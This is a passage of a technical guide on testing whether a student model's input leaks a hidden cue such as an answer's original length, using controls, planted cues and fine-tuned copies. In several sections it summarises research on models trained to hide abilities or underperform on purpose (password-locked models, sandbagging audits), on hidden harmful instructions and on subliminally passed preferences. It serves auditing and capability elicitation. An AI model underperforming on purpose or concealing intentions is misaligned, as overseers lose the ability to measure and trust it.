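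One can also shuffle the cue only among answers to the same question. The question then predicts length as well as before, but the shortened answer no longer does. Comparing the real copy with copies trained on this data isolates what the answer adds. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) describes the general method, which keeps the influence of a known third factor and removes the direct link. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both kinds of control on probes of language models. One gave all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning a single random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position.

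### Planted cues

If all the controls come out as they should and the copy scores zero on length, the input may contain no trace of length, or the copy may have missed one. To test how well the copy detects traces, the developer can add an artificial one to the data, train a fresh copy and see whether the score rises.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted signals in film reviews and online comments to test methods that highlight the words a classifier relies on. In the simplest version, a single made-up word indicated the label. In one harder version, the word indicated the label only if a second word was also present. In another, the order of two words indicated the label. For both harder versions, they also added one of the words to ordinary examples, where it didn't indicate the label. BERT models trained on this data labelled 99.9% of the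 planted test examples correctly on average, while models trained without the signals got 50%.

Those signals were always right, so finding them only shows that a training run works. A real trace of length will be right only some of the time, and the developer can imitate that with a weighted coin. For each answer, the planted signal matches the true cue with probability q and otherwise points the other way. If long and short answers are equally common, the signal carries

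1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

A signal carries 0.03 bits if it is right 60% of the time, 0.12 bits if it is right 70% of the time, and 0.28 bits if it is right 80% of the time.

The signals should also vary in how hard they are to notice. An easy one is a stock phrase, with "in short" for one group and "in sum" for the other. A harder and more realistic one uses the shortening tool. The developer asks for two versions of every answer, one with four points and one with six, and flips the coin to choose which version goes in the student input. To use this signal, a copy has to count the points in an answer.

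The developer still needs a rule for deciding when a planted signal has been detected, and medical laboratories have a suitable one. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* describes a test that measures a bacterial molecule in sputum. The researchers took 120 measurements of blank samples, which lacked the molecule, and set a limit at the average plus 1.645 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one blank in twenty will exceed that limit. They took another 120 measurements of samples spiked with small known amounts of the molecule, because laboratories define the detection limit as the lowest amount a test consistently detects. In the leakage test, copies trained on shuffled labels serve as the blanks, and copies trained on planted cues serve as the spiked samples.

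With this rule, the developer can replace "the copy found nothing" with a statement such as "the copy would have found a trace in the choice of words that was right 60% of the time". The statement applies only to signals like the ones the developer planted. If the only planted signal was a stock phrase, a null result gives little reassurance about density, the more likely trace in a summary.

### A test sheet for the grading example

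The sheet below covers a company whose graders favour long answers. The same chatbot wrote all the answers. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cue | Original word count above or below the median of 310 words |
| Student input | Grading instructions, question and shortened answer, without the grade |
| Data | 5,000 questions with four answers each |
| Split, by question | 14,000 answers for training, 2,000 for validation, 4,000 for the test |
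| Copy | The student's checkpoint before training on grades, with all weights trainable |
| Output | Probabilities of the words "long" and "short" |
| Graders | 20, assigned at random to each answer |
| Limit for a trace in the answer | Average plus 1.645 standard deviations of ten runs with the cue shuffled within questions |

The company sets the limit before it sees any results. It then trains the following copies, and the planted signals are present in the training, validation and test data.

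| What the copy sees or predicts | Score (bits) | Accuracy | Runs above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores the input | 0 | 50% | – |
| Original answers, not shortened | 0.90 | 97% | – |
| Question only | 0.048 | 62% | – |
| **Full student input** | **0.051** | **62%** | **none** |
| Cue shuffled among all training answers | −0.003 | 50% | – |
| One random label per question | −0.002 | 50% | – |
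| Cue shuffled within each question, average of ten runs | 0.047 | 62% | sets the limit at 0.054 |
| Which of the 20 graders marked the answer | −0.004 | 5% | – |
| Planted phrase, right 60% of the time | 0.074 | 65% | 10 of 10 |
| Planted number of points, right 60% of the time | 0.053 | 63% | 4 of 10 |
| Planted number of points, right 70% of the time | 0.128 | 69% | 10 of 10 |

The copy can tell long answers from short ones when it sees the originals, so the training works. The three controls that should score at chance do. The ten runs with the cue shuffled within questions have a standard deviation of 0.004 bits, which puts the limit at 0.047 + 1.645 × 0.004, or 0.054. The full student input scores 0.051, below the limit, and the question alone accounts for almost all of that score.

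The company can conclude that about 0.05 bits leak through the question and that it found no trace of length in the shortened answers. The copy would probably have found a trace in the choice of words that was right 60% of the time. It would probably also have found a trace in the number of points that was right 70% of the time, but it usually missed a weaker one. Even ten detections in ten runs leave some doubt, because a copy that finds the signal only three times in four would still find it in all ten runs about one time in eighteen.

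Shortening the answers further would not reduce the leak through the question. The company could instead choose training data with two long and two short answers to each question, so that the question no longer predicts the length. The company would then have to repeat the test on the new data. Whether a leak of 0.05 bits does any harm depends on how much it helps the student predict the graders' errors, which the copy's score for length does not measure.

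### Common mistakes

Most mistakes leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The word count is still in a file name or header | Almost perfect accuracy after very little training |
| The grade is in the input | The score drops sharply once the developer removes the grade |
| The same questions are on both sides of the split | Higher accuracy on repeated questions than on new ones, and random labels per question come out above chance |
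| The training run failed | The training loss stays near the baseline, and the copy misses even an easy planted cue |
| The copy is overconfident | Accuracy above chance with a score of zero or less |
| The answer format does not suit the scoring program | Many outputs match none of the categories |
| The copy's input is cut off too early | The copy finds a planted cue at the start of the text and misses the same cue at the end |
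| The developer chose settings using the test data | The score falls on a fresh set of questions |

Results below chance also need an explanation. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, trained a classifier to tell genuine text from machine-written alternatives in multiple-choice questions, using only surface statistics such as word length. On code, its AUC was 0.416, worse than guessing. Xin read ten of the questions and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, so the two classes were nearly identical.

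That explains why there was little to learn, but a classifier that learned nothing should score 0.5. The difference may come from how the data was split. If options from one question fell on both sides of the split, a flexible classifier could memorise the wrong options and then reject the correct one because it looked just like them. Xin's simpler classifier, which is less able to memorise, scored 0.503 on the same code. A leakage test could have the same problem if a long and a short answer to one question became almost identical after shortening and landed on opposite sides of the split.

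## What small classifiers, prompts and fine-tuning each miss

Fine-tuning a copy of a large student takes a lot of compute. Training a small classifier on the same cue labels would take much less, as would showing the student a shortened answer and asking whether the original was long. Either method could replace fine-tuning if it detected as much of the cue as the copy does. Researchers have mostly compared the methods on identifying a text's source or writer, which are easy to record, so the evidence about length is indirect.

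### What stronger classifiers add

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers of different strengths to identify which language model wrote a text. They used 10,000 training texts from each model and tested three groups: five commercial chatbots, four smaller models that follow instructions, and the base versions of those four, which had only been trained to continue text. The strongest classifier used LLM2vec, which turns a large language model into a text encoder.

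| Classifier | Five chatbots | Four instruction-following models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.1% | 91.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-2 | 92.1% | 92.3% | 80.2% |
| LLM2vec | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

BERT probably does well on chatbots because their text has conspicuous features, such as bold headings and stock openings. A classifier given only the formatting, with the words masked, identified the right model 73.1% of the time for chatbots and 38.5% for base models. A good shortening tool also removes conspicuous features, so the base-model results are probably the better guide for the leakage test.

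The difference is larger in bits. If each classifier gave its guess a confidence equal to its accuracy and divided the rest equally among the other sources, BERT would score 0.54 bits on base models and LLM2vec would score 1.25. A developer who relied on BERT would set the ceiling at less than half of what a stronger model can recover.

Size is only part of the explanation. GPT-2 is also an early model, yet it beat BERT by 14 points on base models. Its training on continuing web text, which is also how base models write, may have helped. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), the task was to tell which language model had written a C program. An encoder from CodeT5, a model family pretrained on code, reached 97.6% on a two-way version and beat every baseline, including a fine-tuned Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. However, the researchers had trained only a small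 set of added weights in the Qwen2 model. A small classifier that suits the material is therefore a useful check on the copy.

When traces are strong and data is plentiful, the choice of classifier hardly matters. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 training texts from each of five model families. They fine-tuned four encoders from earlier work, including Sun and colleagues' classifier, and all four identified the right family for at least 99.5% of new texts written under the same conditions. Methods that only computed statistics from existing language models scored between 44% and 76%.

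Logistic regression can also identify which model wrote a text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from different families to answer 799 prompts. Logistic regression on features such as punctuation, grammar, word choice and meaning named the right model 81.4% of the time, where guessing gets 12.5%. A small neural network did not do consistently better. Accuracy with the same features fell to between 61% and 72% when the task was to tell two Llama models apart. Related models are also hard for stronger classifiers to tell apart. Sun and colleagues got only 59.8% with LLM2vec on four sizes of one Qwen model.

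Modarres and colleagues represented each answer by an embedding from an existing model, and logistic regression on these embeddings reached 66.0% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 83.8% when they subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt. This removes what the answers share because they answer the same question. A student that grades several answers together could similarly compare each answer with the others.

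### Traces that survive shortening

Sun and colleagues also asked the instruction-following models to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and LLM2vec's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. It fell to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. The length experiment shows that 100 words are enough to identify a source. But the models wrote those answers short, so it does not show which cues remain after a tool shortens a longer answer.

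Their rewriting experiments are closer to what the grading company does. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the chatbots' answers and trained a new classifier on each version. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries, which are the closest match. A classifier that was right 58.1% of the time, and whose confidence matched that accuracy, would score about 0.50 bits out of a possible 2.32. So a company that summarised answers to hide their source would still leak substantial information about it.

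Shuffling the words of the chatbots' answers left the classifiers' accuracy at 88.9%, so most of the signal was in which words the chatbots used. Paraphrasing and translation change the words, so the high accuracy on those versions must come largely from content and structure. A summary keeps less of both. A shortening tool that only replaces telltale words may likewise do little to hide how long the original answer was, since a longer answer usually contains more content.

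Modarres and colleagues tested how well small classifiers can detect such traces. They had a language model paraphrase each answer in full, then removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. Logistic regression still identified the right model 55.9% of the time, so even a small classifier can show that an attempt to hide a source has failed. The study did not include a large fine-tuned model, so we don't know how much more one would have detected.

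Accuracy also depends on the number of training texts. Sun and colleagues' classifier reached 40.3% on the instruction-following models with only ten training texts, and its accuracy rose until it levelled off at around 10,000. These results were for unaltered texts, and fainter traces in summaries may take more examples to learn.

### Recognising annotators and authors

Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise annotators in 2019, and the results varied widely between datasets. They reported F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of an annotator's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to that annotator. The five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, each wrote between 1,200 and 1,900 questions, and F1 for them was between 0.76 and 0.91. For MNLI, in which annotators write one sentence to go with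 another, F1 stayed below 0.5 even though the top five had each written between about 10,000 and 39,000 examples.

BERT's score alone cannot show whether a single sentence written to order carries little personal style or BERT missed the style that was there. The difference matters because Geva and colleagues also found that giving BERT the annotator's identifier raised its MNLI accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%. A student that could recognise the annotators from the text might get some of that benefit and also learn their habits.

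Later work with larger models suggests that small ones do miss traces of authorship. In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if two German social media texts had the same author. The training and test data had no authors in common, so a model had to compare styles instead of remembering people. The best of the older methods, which included logistic regression on letter patterns and a network built on BERT, reached an average F1 of 0.74. Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.83 after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning could probably do better, because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The texts were about as long as a shortened answer, averaging under 70 words for single Reddit posts and 34 for tweets.

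### Classifiers that read hidden states

Without changing the student's weights, a developer could also train a small classifier on its hidden states, the numbers the student computes as it reads. This takes little compute because the student has to read each text only once. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed two ways such a classifier can give false reassurance.

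Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the first network's hidden states, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. (The race labels were estimated automatically from location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect.) By the end, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, about as good as guessing. They then froze the first network and trained a new classifier with the adversary's design on the same data. This classifier was right 56.0% of the time, or 63.1% when the experiment used a different main task.

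The fresh classifier probably did better because it trained on fixed hidden states, while the adversary had to keep up with hidden states that training kept changing to defeat it. Larger adversaries did not help on the sentiment task. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, which was still above chance. The same problem could arise if the grading company trained its shortening tool to fool a particular classifier.

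Reading hidden states instead of text also gives false reassurance. When Elazar and Goldberg trained the whole network to predict race from the tweets, accuracy was 83.9%. It was only 64.5% from the hidden states of a sentiment network trained without an adversary, because that network had already discarded much of the information. If every guess is made with equal confidence, 56.0% accuracy corresponds to 0.01 bits and 83.9% to 0.36 bits. The student will read the text and can change its weights, so the higher figure is relevant for a ceiling.

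Elazar and Goldberg's networks are old and small, and a modern language model's hidden states may lose less information. In their 2018 paper, they also predicted race with 84.7% accuracy from the hidden states of DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emoji suited each one. That task is broader than classifying sentiment as positive or negative, and DeepMoji had evidently kept more information about who wrote the tweet. Testing the hidden states of a large pretrained student may therefore be a fair first check, but only fine-tuning shows what the student could recover after changing them.

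### Asking the model directly

Prompting takes the least effort of the three methods, but it can fail badly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed language models two summaries of a news article, one their own and one by a person or another model, and asked them to pick their own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time, and the skill carried over from one collection of news articles to another.

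Part of the trouble with prompting was the format. Across their experiments, reversing the order of the two summaries changed Llama 2's choice in 89% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and GPT-4's in 25%, so the researchers averaged over both orders. When they showed the models one summary at a time, as a leakage test normally would, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than guessing.

Those models are old, and newer ones follow instructions much better, but a smaller model trained for the task can still beat them. On 480 pairs of texts, Kiefer and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma 3 beat GPT-5 by 0.08 in F1, even though GPT-5 is far more capable in general and they tried prompts that told it to analyse style first. So if a developer prompts a strong student and it scores near chance, fine-tuning might still raise the score.

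*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, October 2026) measured more directly what prompting misses. Amram told a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that it secretly wished to harm the user but had no opportunity, and so should act helpfully. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about receiving too much change. Amram removed any answer with visible signs of the instruction and tried to tell the remaining answers from those the model gave without the instruction.

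Amram's method does not ask a model for a verdict. It uses the base version of Olmo to calculate how probable each answer is after two different descriptions of the assistant:

score = log P(answer | description A) − log P(answer | description B).

A positive score favours description A. Amram added up the scores of 30 answers and got an AUC of 0.94, where guessing gets 0.5. Amram also showed both possible instructions to GPT-4.1 and to the model that wrote the answers, and asked which instruction had produced each answer. Pooled in the same way, their replies gave AUCs of 0.48 and 0.36 respectively. The base version of a different model, Qwen, reached 0.82 on the same answers.

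Some prompted classifiers could detect the difference between the groups but failed because they had no labels. In one experiment, Amram compared number sequences from a model told to love owls with sequences from a model without that instruction. The two prompted classifiers had AUCs of 0.02 and 0.21. An AUC of 0.02 means the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly but had them the wrong way round. A few labelled examples would have been enough to reverse its answers. In a leakage test the developer has thousands of labelled examples, so there is little reason to rely on a prompt without them.

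Pooling explains much of the high AUC. The AUC for distinguishing a model with a preference for owls from one with a preference for trains was 0.62 with a single number sequence and 0.96 with 30. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, pooling 30 of them multiplies the separation by √30, or about 5.5, which would raise an AUC of 0.62 to 0.95. Pooling can also help identify a source or an annotator, if the student processes many of their texts together and can identify which ones belong together. It can't help recover an answer's original length in this way, because each answer has its own.

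### Likelihoods as a second way to read the copy

Amram's main experiments compare likelihoods with prompts, not with fine-tuned classifiers, so they do not show that fine-tuning would have missed the hidden instruction. Ko and colleagues did compare likelihoods with fine-tuned classifiers. Their method, ATLAS, keeps a language model frozen and trains a small set of added weights for each source to predict that source's texts word by word. It then assigns a new text to the source whose weights make the text most probable. It also limits the influence of any single token, so that a few unusual words can't decide the result.

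ATLAS and the fine-tuned encoders were tested on subjects and model versions absent from the training data. Sun and colleagues' classifier was the best of the encoders when both the subject and the model version were new.

| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects and versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects and a new writing prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions of the models | 72.0% | 84.3% |
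| Both changes | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The two methods are equally good under familiar conditions, but likelihoods are clearly better when conditions change. This is perhaps because a classifier only has to learn the differences that most easily separate the training texts, and those differences may not hold in new conditions. In the leakage test, the student usually trains on the same kind of data as the copy, so the first row is the closest match. The other rows matter if the developer wants to hold out topics or reuse the result for answers from newer chatbots.

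The same idea would work for length. The developer would fine-tune one copy to continue shortened answers that were originally long, and another to continue those that were originally short. If both groups are equally common, the two likelihoods give

P(long | answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

where the score is the natural log of the answer's probability under the first copy minus the natural log under the second. The developer can then calculate the log loss in the usual way. Amram found that such scores exaggerate the evidence, so the developer needs to correct them on validation data first.

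An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows why a second method is worthwhile. They trained LLM2vec, a strong classifier, on thousands of examples to tell two kinds of text from Llama 3.1 apart. In one kind, the model always chose its most probable next token (greedy decoding). In the other, it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. LLM2vec was right only 59.6% of the time, so it missed most of the information that distinguishes the two. Someone with the same Llama model and the original prompts could check whether each token was the most probable one, and would hardly ever be wrong unless the random choices were restricted to very likely tokens.

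### What fine-tuning can miss

Direct tests of fine-tuning need a model with a known ability that it does not normally show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password. They used performance with the password as the ceiling to measure the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a model can do and what a method gets it to show.

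One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on programming and mathematics problems, which call for long answers, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole worked answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter. Cue prediction is like the multiple-choice questions because each label carries only a bit or two of information. The copy may also need more examples than these models did. They had already been trained to answer such questions, but the copy has probably never had to judge the original length of a shortened text.

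The researchers hid the ability through later fine-tuning, which also made it easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had learned the password rule from the start, recovery took two to four times as much data, though it eventually succeeded. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) likewise found prompting unreliable on models trained to underperform, while training on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance.

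More data did not always close the gap. When the demonstrations came from a weaker Llama model and were often wrong, the password-locked models did better than that model but stayed below their ceiling, however many demonstrations they were trained on. On a task of explaining errors in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the models could not imitate them well. Cue labels should be less of a problem because they come from a log. But if the log recorded the length of the wrong version of an answer, the copy would be trained on bad labels, and collecting more of them would not help.

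Training is harder if the copy has to reason in writing, as the student will, because the developer has no examples of good reasoning about lost length to train it on. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples, because it rewards the copy for correct guesses and lets it find its own reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this recovered most of the hidden ability in programming when the model sometimes succeeded to begin with. It did worse in mathematics, where the starting model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. In a long-or-short test, by contrast, the copy is right half the time by luck, so bad reasoning is often rewarded too, and the copy may need a great many attempts to learn to use a faint trace.

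The choice of which weights to train can matter too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studied how a model can pass on a preference through data that appears unrelated to it. The researchers told one model to love cats, for example, and had it write 10,000 number sequences. They then fine-tuned another model on the sequences and asked it about its favourite animal. Llama 3 models barely changed their answers.

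The preference could still be recovered from the sequences. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction that makes the data most probable. It first fits 128 artificial token vectors to the data, then asks the model to put them into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best. In tests on a Qwen model, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal, while most of the other search methods never did. SALVE also recovered the animal from sequences that had barely changed Llama 3.

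The mathematics explains why this is possible. For an instruction s, the average loss on the data is

loss(s) = uncertainty under the true instruction + average gap between the model's probabilities under the true instruction and under s.

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the true instruction has the lowest loss, but it is still hard to find. Hu and colleagues also found that Llama 3 could learn the preference that standard fine-tuning had missed, from the same data, when they changed how they fine-tuned it. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to its instructions during training and testing worked, and so did training only its input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

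This result is a weaker warning for the leakage test than it may seem. The hidden preference belongs to the dataset of 10,000 sequences as a whole and does not vary between sequences. The test does not measure fixed preferences like this one or the graders' general liking for long answers. Hu and colleagues also trained the models to continue numbers and tested them on naming an animal, whereas the copy trains on the same question that the developer later scores. The result is still a good reason not to trust a single training recipe, especially one that trains only some of the weights.

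### Choosing methods for the test

The grading company can start with logistic regression and a BERT-sized network. If either predicts the original length of new answers, the student input leaks, and the company can improve its shortening tool before paying to fine-tune a copy of the student. If neither does, that is only weak evidence that the input doesn't leak, and the company then needs to fine-tune the copy. The copy starts with everything the student learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning can change its hidden states. Training on the cue labels also lets it correct guesses that a prompted model would get backwards.

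The company should then vary how it trains the copy and how it gets predictions from it. It could compare a classification head, a written answer and a pair of copies that score likelihoods, and plant cues to learn which kinds of trace each method can detect. It should choose among the methods using validation data. If a copy with a classification head scores 0.05 bits and the pair of copies scores 0.09, the ceiling is at least 0.09. If the small classifier outperforms every version of the copy, its score becomes the ceiling.

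Trying several fine-tuning recipes does not help when the copy's input lacks information that the student sees, such as other answers from the same source. It also does not guarantee that the copy will use everything it learned in pretraining, because fine-tuning may be unable to draw out some of that knowledge.

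## How much data and compute the test needs

The test needs training answers to teach the copy the cue and held-out answers to measure the copy's score. Having too few held-out answers makes the score imprecise, which widens its margin of error. If there are too few training answers, the score will be too low, and the margin of error won't reflect this. A single run takes little compute even for a large student, but repeated runs and controls can take far more than the run they check.

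### Held-out answers

If a copy's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a margin of m, the developer therefore needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

When p is 0.5, a margin m of one percentage point requires n to be about 9,600 answers. The 4,000 held-out answers in the earlier test sheet give a margin of about 1.5 points.

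A margin of one point is not enough to detect a one-point leak reliably. If the copy's true accuracy is 51%, half of all test sets of this size will put it below 51%, where the interval still includes 50%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives a formula for the number of examples that will reveal a difference of a given size with a given probability. For an 80% chance of telling a copy from a baseline that is always right half the time, it comes to (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ², where δ is the difference in accuracy:

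| True accuracy | Score if confidence matches accuracy (bits) | Held-out answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 0.001 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 200 |

A uniform leak that takes 19,600 answers to detect is probably too faint to matter. But a copy could also reach 51% by being nearly certain about one answer in fifty and guessing the rest, which would score about 0.02 bits per answer. A few hundred held-out answers would usually be enough to detect that leak from the log loss, because each recognised answer gains almost a full bit. This is another reason to base the decision on the score in bits.

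These numbers assume independent answers. With four answers to each question, the developer may need up to four times as many answers, because in the worst case all four are right or wrong together. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. The test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision calculated without that correction. A developer with a fixed budget should collect more questions and fewer answers to each.

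Comparisons between copies can be more precise than either score alone. Suppose one copy sees the full input and another sees only the question, and each copy's score on the same 4,000 answers has a margin of 0.011 bits. If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the difference between them has a margin of 0.016 bits. But both copies will probably do well on the same answers, and if their scores on individual answers correlate at 0.9, the margin on the difference is only 0.005 bits. Miller recommends calculating the difference for each example and then averaging the differences.

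Rare categories need larger test sets. If 2% of answers were originally longer than 1,500 words, a random test set of 9,600 contains only about 192 of them, and the share that the copy recognises has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against margins based on a normal approximation, like this one, when there are fewer than a few hundred examples. The developer can add more long answers to the test set and give each one less weight in the overall score.

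### Training answers

To find out whether the copy has had enough training data, the developer can train fresh copies on 1,000 answers, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on, and plot the held-out loss against the number of answers (a *learning curve*). If the loss is still falling at the largest size, more data would raise the score, and the developer should not accept a null result. Each run is half the size of the next, so all of them together take less than twice the compute of the largest.

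The start of the curve can be misleading. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 language models on between 200 and 1.6 million examples of translation, summarisation and instruction following. On a logarithmic plot, the loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and finally settled into a nearly straight decline. Their formula for the loss after training on D examples is

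loss(D) = B / (D₀ + D^β) + E.

E is the loss with unlimited data, and B and β set how quickly training approaches it. D₀ represents what the model already knew about the task from pretraining. To see what this shape would mean for the leakage test, suppose a yes/no cue with 0.2 bits to find, and set D₀ to 10,000 and β to 1. The score is then 0.2 × D / (10,000 + D):

| Training answers | Score (bits) | Gain from the last doubling |
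|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.010 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| 8,000 | 0.089 | 0.032 |
| 16,000 | 0.123 | 0.034 |
| 32,000 | 0.152 | 0.029 |
| 64,000 | 0.173 | 0.021 |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 answers would find less than a tenth of the leak, and noise could hide the gain from the first doubling of the data. Nobody has shown that cue prediction follows this formula, and the curve may rise with much less data. Sun and colleagues' classifier had levelled off by about 10,000 texts, and password-locked models needed only a few hundred multiple-choice examples. But a developer can't know in advance how soon the curve will rise.

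A reasonable stopping rule is to keep doubling the fine-tuning data until two doublings in a row leave the score unchanged within its margin of error. The developer should tune the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, at more than one dataset size. Otherwise the score can level off because the learning rate no longer suits the amount of data.

### Cues that the copy learns suddenly

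Even this rule can fail, because on some tasks learning part of a pattern doesn't improve a model's accuracy. Suppose the shortening tool left an even number of commas in long answers and an odd number in short ones. A copy that counted only some of the commas would do no better than chance, so its learning curve could stay flat until it had enough data to learn to count them all.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that small language models generalised only when the training set exceeded a critical size, and only memorised below it. The change was more gradual on language datasets. Larger models had a higher critical size, so a large copy may not need less data than a small one.

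Progress can also be sudden within a single run. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), small transformers trained on simple algorithms performed poorly for many steps and then improved sharply, though their attention patterns had been changing gradually beforehand. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. During 7,500 updates, the networks classified every training example correctly and their training loss varied by less than 8%, but their accuracy on new examples rose from zero to over 90%. So a copy that has memorised its training labels and fails on new answers may still be learning, and a developer who stops when the training loss levels off could miss the leak.

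Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new linear readout to the networks' hidden features, using only training data. It reached 90% accuracy on new examples more than 3,000 updates before the networks did. A developer could fit the same kind of readout to saved versions of the copy to look for progress that the copy's own predictions don't yet show. This would take little extra compute.

These were toy networks, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a training method that takes steps of fixed length even when the gradient is small. A copy can also probably learn traces of an answer's length gradually, because density, the number of points and word choice should each help a little. Sudden learning is a greater concern for cues that leave a trace only in a combination of features. The developer can plant a cue that also depends on a combination and measure how much data and training the copy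 needs to learn it. If the copy never learns the planted cue, a flat curve for the real one is only weak evidence that the real cue doesn't leak.

### Matching the student's data

If the student will train on a million grades, the developer should ideally train the copy on a million cue labels. A trace too faint to learn from 10,000 examples may be learnable from a million, and training rewards the student for learning it if it helps predict the graders' errors. In the earlier crude count, a cue label carried about twice as much information about length as a grade did, so half a million labels might be enough, but that ratio came from one invented example.

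Companies usually have fewer cue records than grades, but they can easily add more for length because cue labels don't require graders. A company can generate more answers with the same chatbot, count the words and run the shortening tool. If it still has access to the chatbots that wrote the original answers, it can also generate more answers with them and record which chatbot wrote each one. Records of past annotators' identities are harder to add because the company can't reconstruct assignments it didn't log.

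If the developer can't get more records, it can make a second copy from a student that has already trained on all the grades. The copy then starts the cue training with anything that student learned about length already in its weights, and a few thousand cue labels may be enough to reveal it. Because the student has to be trained before the test, a company can use the result to decide against deploying the student, but can't save the cost of training it.

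### What a run costs

Each weight in a neural network takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the network reads. Training also has to work backwards through the network, which takes twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Take a student with 70 billion parameters and 10,000 training examples of 512 tokens each. Three passes through the data come to 15.4 million tokens, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is an assumption and depends on the hardware, the run takes about 4.5 GPU-hours. The table uses the same assumptions throughout:

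| Run | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 110 million parameters | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.007 (25 seconds) |
| Copy of the student, all weights | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 |
| The same copy with five learning rates and three random seeds | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | 67 |
| Copy trained on a million examples | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 450 |

Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long it takes to train a model to a set quality, suggest that the estimate is about right. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 0.4 minutes on 512 GPUs, or 3.4 GPU-hours. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports 1.26 minutes on 72 GPUs, or 1.5 GPU-hours. Both runs used recent hardware, different data and a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, so they confirm only the order of magnitude.

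The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, which matters for long inputs. It also counts every parameter, which is right for a dense model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the developer should count only those.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Training all the weights commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this student, because the optimiser stores several numbers for each weight. The developer must therefore have at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, even if the job takes less than half an hour.

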